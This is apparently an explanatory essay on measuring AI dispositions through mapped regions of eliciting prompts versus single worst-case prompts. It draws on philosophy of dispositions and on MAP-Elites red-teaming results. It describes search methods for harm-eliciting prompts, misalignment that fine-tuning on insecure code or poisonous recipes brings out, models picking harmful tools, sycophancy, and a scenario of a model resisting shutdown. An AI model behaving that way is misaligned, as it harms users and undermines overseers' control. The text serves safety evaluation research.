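# Mapped regions of eliciting contexts and worst-case prompts as evidence of AI dispositions

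## What are an eliciting region and a worst case?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, can answer the same request well in one setting and badly in another. People who test models for safety therefore look for the settings that bring out an unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user or helping with a crime. They can report the setting that brings out the behaviour most strongly, called the worst case, or map all the settings that bring it out, called the eliciting region. Either report may serve as evidence of the model's dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise, just as glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

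The two reports can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of their style and looked in each cell for the prompt that drew the most harmful response. Two other AI models scored the responses for harm, from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both had a top score of 1.00, but the search found scores above 0.5 in 370 cells for the Llama model and in only 146 for the OpenAI one.

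### From single contexts to a region

A context is everything the model receives before it responds: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far, documents, tools and any assigned goal. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse nine times and comply the tenth in the same context. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore use the elicitation probability, p(x), which is the chance that one response sampled in context x shows the behaviour. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero p(x), for instance below 0.01, including queries the model refuses on most tries. A tester can easily miss such a context. Even if p(x) is 0.02, a single sample has a 98% chance of not showing the behaviour, and there is about a 13% chance that none of 100 samples will show it.

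The eliciting region is the set of contexts whose p(x) exceeds a chosen threshold t. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read), defines its set of successful attacks in much the same way. The choice of t depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know where the behaviour is the model's normal response might choose 0.5, while someone who fears even one occurrence, as with instructions for a weapon, will choose a far smaller value.

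Measuring the size of a region also requires a weighting, a rule for how much each context counts. A weighting might treat all contexts alike, or might count each by how often it occurs in actual use, which engineers call an operational profile. The size of the region is then its total weight, which can vary greatly with the choice of weighting. According to one hypothesis in *SoK*, successful attacks have a vanishingly small density among all possible strings of tokens (the words and word-pieces a model reads) of a given length. But about 2% of the entries that people submitted to an attack competition succeeded, and those entries, unlike nearly all random strings, were not gibberish. Every benchmark has such a weighting, even if nobody chose it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a single score for a behavioural tendency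 depends on the mix of situations in the test.

Let the weights w(x) add up to 1. Several summaries of the model then compete:

- The worst case is the highest p(x) over a stated set of contexts or, where severity matters more than frequency, the most severe response. A search gives only a lower bound on it, since a worse context may lie where nobody looked.
- The weighted average is the sum of w(x) · p(x) over all contexts. It equals the chance of failure in one use drawn according to the weights.
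- The size at threshold t is the sum of w(x) over the contexts with p(x) > t.
- Density is the share of contexts, within a stated part of the space, that elicit the behaviour. The stated part matters. GPT-OSS-20B's 146 cells come to 64% of the 227 cells that the search managed to fill, but to 23% of the whole grid.

A tester can plot the size of the eliciting region against the threshold t, from 0 to 1. The curve falls as the threshold rises. The area under it is exactly the weighted average, and the threshold at which it reaches zero is the maximum, or worst case, provided every context has some weight. A context with zero weight doesn't affect the curve but can still be the worst case. Publishing the whole curve therefore gives readers both the average and the worst case, whereas the size at one threshold determines neither. The curve doesn't show whether the eliciting contexts form one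 connected area, thin strips or scattered points.

The shift from asking whether a system ever fails to asking how much of its input space fails predates chatbots. Formal verification of a neural network tries to establish that no input violates some property. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) instead estimated the proportion of inputs that violate it, given a model of which inputs occur. They did so because a verdict of "not verifiable" doesn't show how robust the network is.

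### Three models and a million contexts

Suppose there are a million contexts, all of equal weight. Model A always misbehaves in one of them and never in the rest. Model B misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every context. Model C always misbehaves in 1,000 adjacent contexts, which form a family of related conversations, and never elsewhere.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
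| Average p(x) | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Expected failures in a million random uses | 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Region at a threshold of 0.5 | 1 context | none | 1,000 contexts |
| Region at a threshold of 0.01 | 1 context | all contexts | 1,000 contexts |

A and C tie for worst when ranked by the maximum, and B looks fifty times safer. B is worst when ranked by the average, followed by C and then A. At a threshold of 0.5, B has no eliciting region, although it fails about twenty times as often as the other two combined. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 makes B's region the entire space, with no change in the model.

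A real map can flip in the same way. Munshi and colleagues also mapped GPT-5-Mini, found no cell above 0.5, and took this as the ideal outcome for safety. But the model's highest score was 0.50 and its mean 0.47, so a threshold of 0.4 would have put most of its filled cells inside the region. (Their scores measure the harm in a response and not its probability, but the arithmetic of thresholds is the same.)

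In an ordinary test, a tester might draw 1,000 contexts at random and sample one response from each model in each context. The tester would see about 20 failures from B, and would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure from C and a one in a thousand chance of seeing any from A.

Something like Model B exists. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Two of the models also switched order once the researchers had drawn 1,000 samples per request, so a ranking based on single responses may not hold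 under repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues conclude that testers can explore both the range of inputs and the range of outputs for each input, and that most work explores only the inputs. The match to Model B is imperfect because all 313 requests asked for something harmful, which covers only one part of the input space, and p(x) varied widely within that part.

Something similar to Model C appears in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% with a system prompt that resembled the coding material. In another experiment they trained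 on recipes, a fifth of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The usual questions then drew no misaligned answers, but three versions with a maritime theme drew between 1.4% and 8.7%. A tester who tried no maritime prompts would have reported no misalignment. These failure rates are lower than Model C's, which fails every time in its eliciting contexts, so a threshold of 0.5 could exclude much of such a region.

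The equal weights in the example can also understate how often C fails in practice. If its 1,000 contexts made up a tenth of actual use, its average would rise from 0.001 to 0.1 and C would overtake B, with 100,000 failures in a million uses. For model A, equal weights can overstate the failure rate, because a search that optimises prompts can find cases that, as Jones and colleagues point out, are too rare ever to arise in practice.

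A region's shape doesn't affect any figure in the table, so C's figures would stay the same if its 1,000 contexts were scattered at random over the space. But shape matters a good deal to whoever has to find or repair the fault. If the contexts lie together, finding one leads to the others, and a developer may be able to deal with the whole family at once, whereas scattered contexts have to be found one by one. The two models with equal top scores also differed in shape. Llama-3-8B's failing cells formed what Munshi and colleagues describe as a single massive basin, while GPT-OSS-20B's formed a mosaic in which small changes to a prompt could flip the result.

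Behaviour may also vary between contexts too similar for a grid of 625 cells to distinguish. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, 25 times each, and found that innocent rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment with an even smaller change. Researchers appended one or a few random tokens to test questions, which barely affected the meaning, and sampled 30 responses to each variant from a misaligned model. The average "evilness" score varied substantially between variants. Whether two contexts count as adjacent therefore depends on the map someone has chosen, and a model may behave quite differently in neighbouring contexts.

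### Three questions that need different figures

Much of the disagreement about which figure is best comes from treating three questions as one: how often the model will fail in use, whether someone can make it fail, and what the model is like.

The right figure for how often a model fails in use is the average p(x) under the operational profile. Multiplying this average by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, and the calculation doesn't use the maximum or the shape. If a single failure would be a disaster, the right figure is instead the chance of at least one failure in n uses, which is 1 minus the product of 1 − p(x) over those uses. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and try to forecast it from the upper tail of an ordinary sample. They found that it can be high even when no single query has a high p(x). Over a million random uses, the aggregate risk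 is about 63% for Model A and practically 100% for Models B and C.

Whether someone can make the model fail depends on what that person knows. An attacker who knows the right context succeeds on the first attempt against A or C. Against B, every context works equally well, so any attacker needs 50 attempts on average and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 150. An attacker who draws contexts at random needs on average a million attempts against A and 1,000 against C. The maximum failure rate therefore describes the danger from a well-informed attacker and the average describes the danger from an ignorant one, and neither reliably indicates the other. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that there is still a wide gap between looking safe in casual use and being safe under attack.

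What a model is like depends on its dispositions, which AI evaluators call propensities when they try to measure them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. A single success is enough to prove a capability, but a single failure may come from a one-in-a-million context and so show little about what the model tends to do.

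*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) separates propensity from capability by offering a model a safe tool and a harmful tool that would both complete its task, so that its choice does not depend on its skill. OpenAI's O4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases. When the researchers gave that tool an innocuous name, without changing its function or the warnings about it, the figure rose to 59.3%, though the model's abilities were the same. A propensity therefore seems better described as a pattern across contexts than as a single number. Philosophers disagree about how much of a pattern a disposition requires.

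Even a large region does not show which disposition is at work. Suppose a tester builds a scenario in which a model resists being shut down. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two possible explanations. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easily led that a carefully built scenario could draw almost any behaviour from it. Counting failures cannot distinguish the two, so Järviniemi and colleagues propose varying features of the scenario, such as whether the model is under threat, to see how the behaviour changes. They set 12 features at random, independently of one another, in 11 simulated environments, and used regression to separate the effect of each. Features strategically relevant to the model's situation, such as a conflict of goals, explained its misconduct about as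 well as features that were not, such as the date of the scenario or an instruction to act independently. A region is useful for this kind of test because of what its contexts have in common. Model C's thousand contexts may share a subject or a motive that a tester can vary, while Model A's region has only one context, so there is nothing within it to compare.

Regulation also combines these questions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published among the *AI Act Documents*, lists propensities separately from capabilities as a source of risk. Developers who sign it agree to test at least as hard as the relevant misusers could and to match the conditions of expected use, which covers both attack and frequency. But the code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and propensities to measure the full range it could reach. That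 is sensible for capabilities, where the aim is to find the upper limit, but a tester who strengthens a propensity in order to measure it may no longer be measuring the propensity the model had.

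## How many situations must bring out a behaviour before it counts as a disposition?

The simple conditional analysis, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed, defines a disposition by what would happen in one kind of situation. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone dropped it. An evaluator who reports that a model would lie in a certain context makes a claim of the same form. If this analysis were right, testing one well-chosen context would be enough to establish whether the model has the disposition, and there would be little reason to map the others.

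Most philosophers now reject the simple conditional analysis, which says that an object has a disposition if and only if it would respond in the relevant way when tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample. A fink changes the disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a device might make a dead electrical wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead. A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as packing material does for a fragile glass. A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam hears it and comes to tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

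Dispositions can also be masked or mimicked in language models. A filter that deletes harmful answers before the user sees them is a mask, since the model's tendency to write them is unchanged. A model that recites a villain's lines because the system prompt casts it in a play may only be mimicking malice. Behaviour in one context can therefore hide a disposition or suggest one that isn't there.

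### The concrete block and the crystal glass

One reply is to make the "if" more exact, so that it excludes interference. Fragility might be the disposition to break after a fall of one metre, on Earth, onto a surface of a stated hardness, through air of a stated density. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that no amount of precision will help. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that withstands heavy blows, but breaks through a chain reaction if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. If the exact definition happens to name those conditions, the block counts as fragile, which it plainly isn't. Conversely, a crystal glass might break in every kind of fall except one, and it would count as sturdy if the definition happened to name that one.

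A single conditional is also a poor fit for dispositions that come in degrees, because it is either true or false, while a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler. Nor does it suit dispositions that have no particular trigger. A talkative person, for example, talks when happy and when sad, in company and alone.

Manley and Wasserman's solution is a principle they call PROP: an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is one specific way for C to come about, such as one exact kind of fall. A single case in which the block breaks or the crystal glass survives makes little difference to the proportion. PROP also allows for degrees, because the more fragile of two objects is the one that would break in more of the cases.

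Under PROP, whether a language model has a disposition depends on the size of the eliciting region. The most effective prompt that a search finds may be only the model's Achilles' heel. The prompt's working every time is not evidence against this, because the concrete block also breaks every time it lands on its weak corner in the right way.

Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when a soprano sings at it or when pressure builds up slowly, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it to a room at a different temperature. If we define fragility by one trigger, such as a hammer blow, every fragile thing may well pass the test, but a glass that shattered on the floor would not have manifested its fragility. If we instead group all the triggers as "stress", a fragile vase that survives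 a change of temperature refutes the definition, because it underwent stress and didn't break. An evaluator who defines a model's disposition to lie by the prompt that best elicits lying faces the first problem, and would have to attribute lies in any other context to something else. One who says that the model lies "under pressure" faces the second, since the model may resist most kinds of pressure.

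### A suitable proportion of what?

In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter (2011) accepts that dispositions are a matter of proportion but thinks PROP needs repair. Suppose an object has a 99% chance of breaking in any fall. It is surely fragile. But on the standard reading, "it would break if it fell in this way" is true only if the object breaks in all the closest possible situations in which it falls in that way. In some of those situations it survives by chance. So none of the exact conditionals is true, and by PROP the object isn't fragile at all.

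Manley and Wasserman considered replacing "would" with "would probably". Vetter points out that this requires two cut-offs, one for how probable breaking must be in each kind of fall and another for how many kinds of fall must reach that probability. Vetter prefers to count each individual occasion, including its outcome, as a separate case, so that only one proportion remains.

Both options have exact equivalents in the measurement of models. The two cut-offs are the threshold t on the elicitation probability and the minimum size of the region above t. Vetter's single proportion is the average elicitation probability, if each sampled response counts as one case. The choice matters for Model B, which misbehaves with probability 0.02 in every context. There is no context in which B would misbehave, or even probably would, so with either wording it has no disposition to misbehave. If we count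 responses instead, B has the disposition to a greater degree than Model A, which has one bad context in a million, or Model C, which has a family of a thousand.

The next objection is Vetter's, who asks what the "suitable" proportion is supposed to be suitable for. A typical fragile thing might break in 70% of the cases in which someone drops it. But fragility may also be the disposition to break in any situation at all. Across all situations, a glass breaks in perhaps under 1% of cases, because in most of them it is sitting safely in a cupboard, and it is no less fragile for that. Manley and Wasserman's character Fred, who is disposed to become violent in the evening, does so on about a third of evenings. The suitable proportion can apparently lie almost anywhere between none and all, so Vetter objects that we learn next to nothing from requiring one.

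The proportion of contexts in which a model misbehaves is meaningful only if we specify which contexts we are counting. Model C misbehaves in 0.1% of all contexts and in 100% of one family of them. Saying that C is disposed to misbehave sounds like an exaggeration, but it is true that C is disposed to misbehave in conversations of that family. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes is a real example.

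A critic could abuse this freedom by shrinking the denominator until it included only Model A's one bad context, and A would then score 100% as well. Likewise, the concrete block is disposed to break when it lands on that corner in just that way, but nobody would call it fragile. A narrower denominator therefore needs some independent reason. A fair test is whether one can describe the family of contexts without mentioning the failures, for example as "questions about the sea" rather than "the prompts that produced the behaviour".

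Vetter's own solution is to drop triggers from the definition and always count all situations. The required proportion is then always low, and Vetter argues in *Dispositions without Conditionals* that the right term for it is "a few". The same paper contrasts "fragile" with "breakable". Steel bridges sometimes break, which shows that they are breakable but not that they are fragile. One case is enough for "breakable". Likewise, a single successful prompt supports the claim that someone can make a model misbehave.

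Vetter thinks one case isn't enough for fragility, however ordinary it is. A block that breaks only when it lands on its one weak corner isn't fragile, even though landing on that corner may be as normal as landing on any other, and more normal than any of the ways of breaking a champagne glass. By the same reasoning, a single prompt that brings out a behaviour isn't enough for a disposition, even if it looks like everyday use, though such a prompt is more worrying in practice than a strange one.

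Counting situations is also a problem, because the sets of possible situations are infinite, and infinite sets of very different extent can have the same number of members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a non-arbitrary standard for comparing them as a tremendous task. Counting is easier for language models than for vases, because a model reads at most a fixed number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its possible contexts are finite, though astronomically many. How much weight each context should get is still an open question.

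Vetter suggests counting how many of a finite set of cases bring out the behaviour, with the cases chosen to make the circumstances as varied as possible. Suppose Ann gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her, however slightly, and never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or politely tell her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if the two are angry in about the same share of cases, we would call Betty more irascible, and her anger is harder to avoid. Model C resembles Ann. A model that failed in a thousand unrelated contexts would resemble Betty, and on this view it would have a stronger disposition than Model C even though their regions were the same size. The grid that Munshi and colleagues used partly follows this approach, because it gives every style the same weight, though the most harmful prompt in each cell is hardly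 a typical case.

### Can one case be enough?

On a rival account, the Possibility View, a single case is always enough. A thing is fragile if and only if there is at least one accessible possible situation in which it manifests fragility. Part of the argument is linguistic, since it sounds contradictory to say that a glass isn't breakable but that someone can break it, and the same goes for the French and Spanish equivalents. Without two qualifications, the view would make Model A's one context count as much as Model C's thousand.

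The first is the word "accessible". The circumstances in which people talk about an object determine which possibilities they consider. People who call the concrete block sturdy ignore its weak corner, just as people who say they can't walk through a wall ignore the minute chance that quantum mechanics allows. Among people who regularly strike that corner, the possibility is no longer far-fetched, and it becomes natural to call the block "fragile", though the block itself hasn't changed.

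The other qualification is that an object manifests fragility only when it breaks easily, which often means under little force. Crushing a block of marble with a bulldozer doesn't show that marble is fragile. One vase is therefore more fragile than another if it can break under a weaker blow, regardless of how many ways each can break.

Defenders of the Possibility View also have an argument against counting situations. Suppose some bulls get angry when they see red or green (r-bulls), and others are exactly like them except that the sight of green kills them instantly (g-bulls). The r-bulls get angry in more situations, because dead bulls don't get angry, so a proportional account counts them as more irascible. But it seems an open question whether they are, and on the Possibility View the answer depends on how weak a provocation is enough to anger each kind. Similarly, a model that crashes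 in half its contexts would seem less disposed to a bad behaviour on a proportional account, but only because it can't show the behaviour after crashing.

On the Possibility View, the context that matters most for a language model is the mildest one that brings out the behaviour. Neither the maximum nor the average measures how mild that context is. A search for the most harmful response, with no limit on the prompt, can succeed by using an extreme prompt, so finding the mildest context would need a different search. The requirement that the behaviour occur "easily" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a gentle prompt is enough or that each attempt is likely to succeed. Model B meets only the first condition, because it needs no provocation but takes fifty attempts on average.

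The first qualification is the weak point. Whether a strike on the block's corner counts as far-fetched seems to depend on how often people strike it there, so choosing the accessible cases requires a judgement about frequency, which the view was supposed to avoid. This also makes the block's fragility depend on how the people around it behave. Vetter treats most dispositions as belonging to the object itself, whatever surrounds it, but allows exceptions such as vulnerability. Whether a city is vulnerable depends on its defences and on where the enemy is. The distinction is useful for AI because "vulnerable to attack" partly describes a model's surroundings, including its filters and likely attackers, while "disposed to deceive" is meant to describe the model itself.

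The accounts give different verdicts on the three models. Suppose that Model A's one bad context lies outside Model C's family:

| Account | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact conditional, about the model's worst context | disposed | not disposed | disposed |
| PROP, share of contexts in which the model would misbehave | 0.0001% | 0% | 0.1% |
| PROP, share of single responses | 0.0001% | 2% | 0.1% |
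| PROP, share of single responses within C's family | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Possibility View | only if people take its one context seriously | disposed | only if people take its family seriously |

Only the exact conditional, which few philosophers still defend, classifies A as misaligned without further argument. The verdict on B depends on whether we count contexts or responses, and the verdict on C depends on how wide a range of contexts we consider. A report that gives only the worst context therefore omits information that nearly all of these accounts need. A report that gives only the size of a region is better but still incomplete, because it omits how mild the contexts are and how much they vary.

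### Traits as distributions

Personality psychology had a similar dispute. From the late 1960s, Walter Mischel and others argued that people behave so differently from one situation to the next that broad traits predict little. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) includes this variation in its definition of a trait, which it describes as a density distribution of states. A state is, for example, how extraverted a person's behaviour is over a short time, and the distribution shows how often the person acts at each level. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but her distribution is centred higher than other people's. The theory also has an explanatory part, which covers the mechanisms that make a person react differently to different situations.

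The distribution of a person's behaviour across contexts can be wide. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, on 26 psychological characteristics. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variance, though this figure includes measurement error, so the true share may be lower. Few people would conclude that these users have no character. Likewise, a model whose behaviour varies greatly between contexts may have a stable disposition, provided that the distribution of its behaviour is stable.

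A language model's density distribution shows how the probability of eliciting the behaviour varies across all contexts. Model B's distribution is a single spike at 0.02, while Model C's has nearly all contexts at zero and a small fraction at one. The distribution holds the same information as a curve of region size against threshold, and neither shows which contexts have which probabilities.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda kept that information by describing a person with a stable set of if-then patterns, or signature, each linking a situation to a behaviour. Two boys may hit other children equally often, one when his peers tease him and the other when an adult scolds him. A teacher would say that they have different problems, even though their averages are equal. Model C has a clear signature, but Model B has none because it behaves the same way everywhere.

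Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower and an upper limit for a propensity such as risk aversion, since a model can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. They assume that a model will probably succeed if its own level falls between the limits. The signature is then a region of failures predicted by a single hidden level, rather than a list, and it consists of the tasks whose limits exclude that level. If the observed failures fit this region, they provide evidence of one underlying disposition that a single failure could not.

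Industrial psychologists also distinguish typical from maximum performance, which bears on worst cases. Klehe and Latham (2013), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, connect Cronbach's division of selection tests into typical and maximum with the work of Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli on job performance. People show their maximum over a short period when they know they are being assessed and try their hardest. Sackett and his colleagues measured both kinds of performance in supermarket cashiers and found that the fastest in a short test were often not the fastest on an ordinary day. Tests of maximum performance measure knowledge, skill and ability. A search for the worst prompt is the same sort of test, so its result is closer to a capability than to a propensity. The parallel is loose, though, because the cashiers made the effort themselves,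 while in a prompt search the tester makes it.

### Do language models have traits in this sense?

Several studies from 2026 have applied these ideas to models, and the largest found modest evidence that models behave consistently across tasks. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of AI agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They removed the average effects of the task and of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), then tested 318 features of behaviour. Models showed 179 of these features reliably within one kind of task. Of those, 118 also held up across tasks, and 79 of the 118 also distinguished one model from another.

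About a third of the features that looked stable on one kind of task did not carry over to others, and a tester who had used only one kind would have mistaken them for general traits. A feature needed an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks to count as carrying over. The features that did carry over concern style, such as stating a plan before acting, so they don't show that misconduct is equally stable. Asking the models about their traits was no substitute for testing their behaviour. Their scores for energetic behaviour had a correlation of 0.07 with their own reports of extraversion, whereas Zhao and colleagues give about 0.30 as the usual figure for matched traits and behaviour in humans.

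*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It profiles nine models in different registers: making decisions in the first person, giving advice and carrying out tasks. Two random halves of the questions within a register gave nearly the same profile (correlation 0.93), but the correlation between registers averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97, so the dependence on context is not just noise. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) likewise finds that repeated questionnaires can identify which model is answering, though the model's profile depends on context.

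There is also weak evidence of if-then structure inside the models. In an experiment in *Beyond Static Personas* (2026), questions on the same topic produced similar internal activations, and the activations for different topics formed separate clusters. But questions on the same topic also share vocabulary, which might explain much of the clustering.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply Whole Trait Theory directly in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They instructed a model to have a high or low level of a trait, then observed it in small talk, a refund dispute, a joint decision and a conversation with someone in distress. The difference between high and low was clearest in the small talk and the joint decision, and weaker in the other two. Han and colleagues suggest that this variation is the kind of flexibility people show rather than inconsistency. They may be right, but the trait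 came from the prompt, so the experiment tests how a model plays an assigned role.

The analogy with persons starts to fail here. A person's traits are separate from the situation, but a sentence in the system prompt can install a trait in a model. Romero and colleagues use system prompts in this way to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. If the context is everything the model receives, then the persona is part of the situation, and the model's own disposition is its tendency to adopt some kinds of persona rather than others. It may adopt them only superficially, since *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) points to evidence that a persona can change how a model describes itself but have little effect on what it does.

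Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) report the most damaging result for the analogy in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models questionnaires that 20,993 people had also answered. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" tends to disagree with "I keep my cool", and the two kinds of item had a correlation of −0.82 across the human sample. Across the models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that rated one kind highly tended to rate the other highly too. Five models chose the same number for every statement. A bias towards one end of the scale, whatever the statement, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The bias was weaker, but still present, in the ten proprietary models.

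A response bias could also distort a map of eliciting contexts. If the harmful option is always labelled B, a model that tends to choose B will have a very large eliciting region even if it has no disposition to do harm. The size of the region doesn't rule out this error, because every context in it has the same flaw. The remedy is the one Meyer and colleagues recommend for questionnaires, which is to include enough items on which the trait and the bias would lead to opposite answers.

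Models can also be sensitive to things that would barely affect a person. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports on 11 models that answered a questionnaire about themselves and then did a task testing for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Three of the models almost reversed their behaviour depending on whether the questionnaire was still in the same session. Risk-taking and stereotyping stayed at about the same level either way.

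In other respects models respond too little to context. Harry and colleagues asked three models value-laden questions on behalf of users with different psychological profiles, and a panicking user received much the same answer as a confident one. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) found that people simulated from fixed personas behave almost identically in every situation, while real people vary far more. Yet Angell and colleagues found that paraphrase alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. The differences a human tester notices between contexts may therefore not be the ones that affect the model. If the variety of a region matters as much as Vetter's example of Ann and Betty suggests, testers have to measure which differences the model responds to, because they can't judge that variety by how the contexts look to them.

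## How are eliciting contexts mapped, and what have the maps shown?

No tester can try every context, and random sampling covers them slowly. Munshi and colleagues used 15,000 queries to try random prompts on Llama-3-8B, and the prompts landed in only 33 of the 625 cells of their grid, presumably because most were alike in style. Automated attacks keep refining whatever has worked best so far, so they tend to return many versions of one prompt. Quality-diversity search is a compromise that looks for the strongest prompt it can find in each of many niches.

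### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, for problems such as designing robots. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought it to the safety testing of language models. A tester who uses it on a language model goes through these steps:

1. Choose a few measurable features of a prompt, called descriptors, such as its length.
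2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Two descriptors with 25 intervals each make a grid of 625 cells.
3. Send the model a starting set of prompts, score each response for how strongly it shows the unwanted behaviour, and put each prompt in the cell that matches its descriptors.
4. Pick a stored prompt at random, alter it, work out which cell the new version belongs in, and score the model's response.
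5. Store the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the cell's occupant. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 4 until the budget runs out.

A new prompt that scores 0.6 replaces the prompt in its cell if that one scored 0.5, but not if it scored 0.7. If the cell is empty, the new prompt is kept even when every other cell holds a prompt that scored 0.9, whereas a search for the single best prompt would discard it.

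Keeping weak prompts helps the search find strong ones, because a prompt that does poorly in its own cell may become the best in another once it is altered. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this with two simplified versions of their search, one that ignored the stored prompts and one that altered prompts only within their own cells. A smaller share of the resulting prompts worked in both versions than in the full search.

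### Equal peaks and unequal maps

The two descriptors in *Manifold of Failure* are how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. A language model rated each prompt on both from 0 to 1. The search started from 100 prompts covering ten kinds of harm and sent each target model 15,000 altered versions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every response on all ten kinds of harm, and the prompt's score was the highest of the ten. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its stored prompt scores above 0.5.

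| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells, out of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Llama-3-8B failed in almost every cell the search reached. GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly on the more direct requests, and its scores varied far more from cell to cell.

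Munshi and colleagues also mapped five other models, with three runs of 3,000 queries each. The highest scores were nearly equal, from 0.97 to 0.99, so ranking the models by worst case would hardly distinguish them, but the number of failing cells ranged from 71 to 146. This is the best evidence so far that maps can distinguish models when worst-case scores can't. However, the count for some models changed greatly between runs, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by more than this variation. The gap between 370 and 146 in the first three maps is larger, but those figures come with no measure of how much they would vary in repeated searches.

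The tie at the top may also come partly from the scale. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that a search can reach the maximum score of any judge that uses a fixed scale, after which the scores no longer separate a bad response from a worse one. Two models that both reach 1.00 may still differ in how harmful their worst responses are, or in how reliably the worst prompt works. A finer measure of the worst case might then separate them without a map. Counts of failing cells can also get close to their maximum. On a 100-cell grid in *Rainbow Teaming*, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which leaves little room for differences between models.

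The location of failures can also distinguish models. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used MAP-Elites to search a grid of 216 cells and filled 36. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had a top score of 0.8. One axis of the grid sorted prompts into six broad types, and each model failed in two of them, but only one of those was the same for both. GPT-4o-mini refused every prompt in the other type where Gemini failed. A developer who knew only the top scores would have no reason to think that the models needed different repairs.

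Mitra's evidence is rough, however. The judge was a simple program that searched for refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 responses found an error rate of about 12%. Every prompt also contained the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request. The map may therefore be better evidence of how the models react to different prompt styles than of what harm they would do.

### Each cell stores its own worst case

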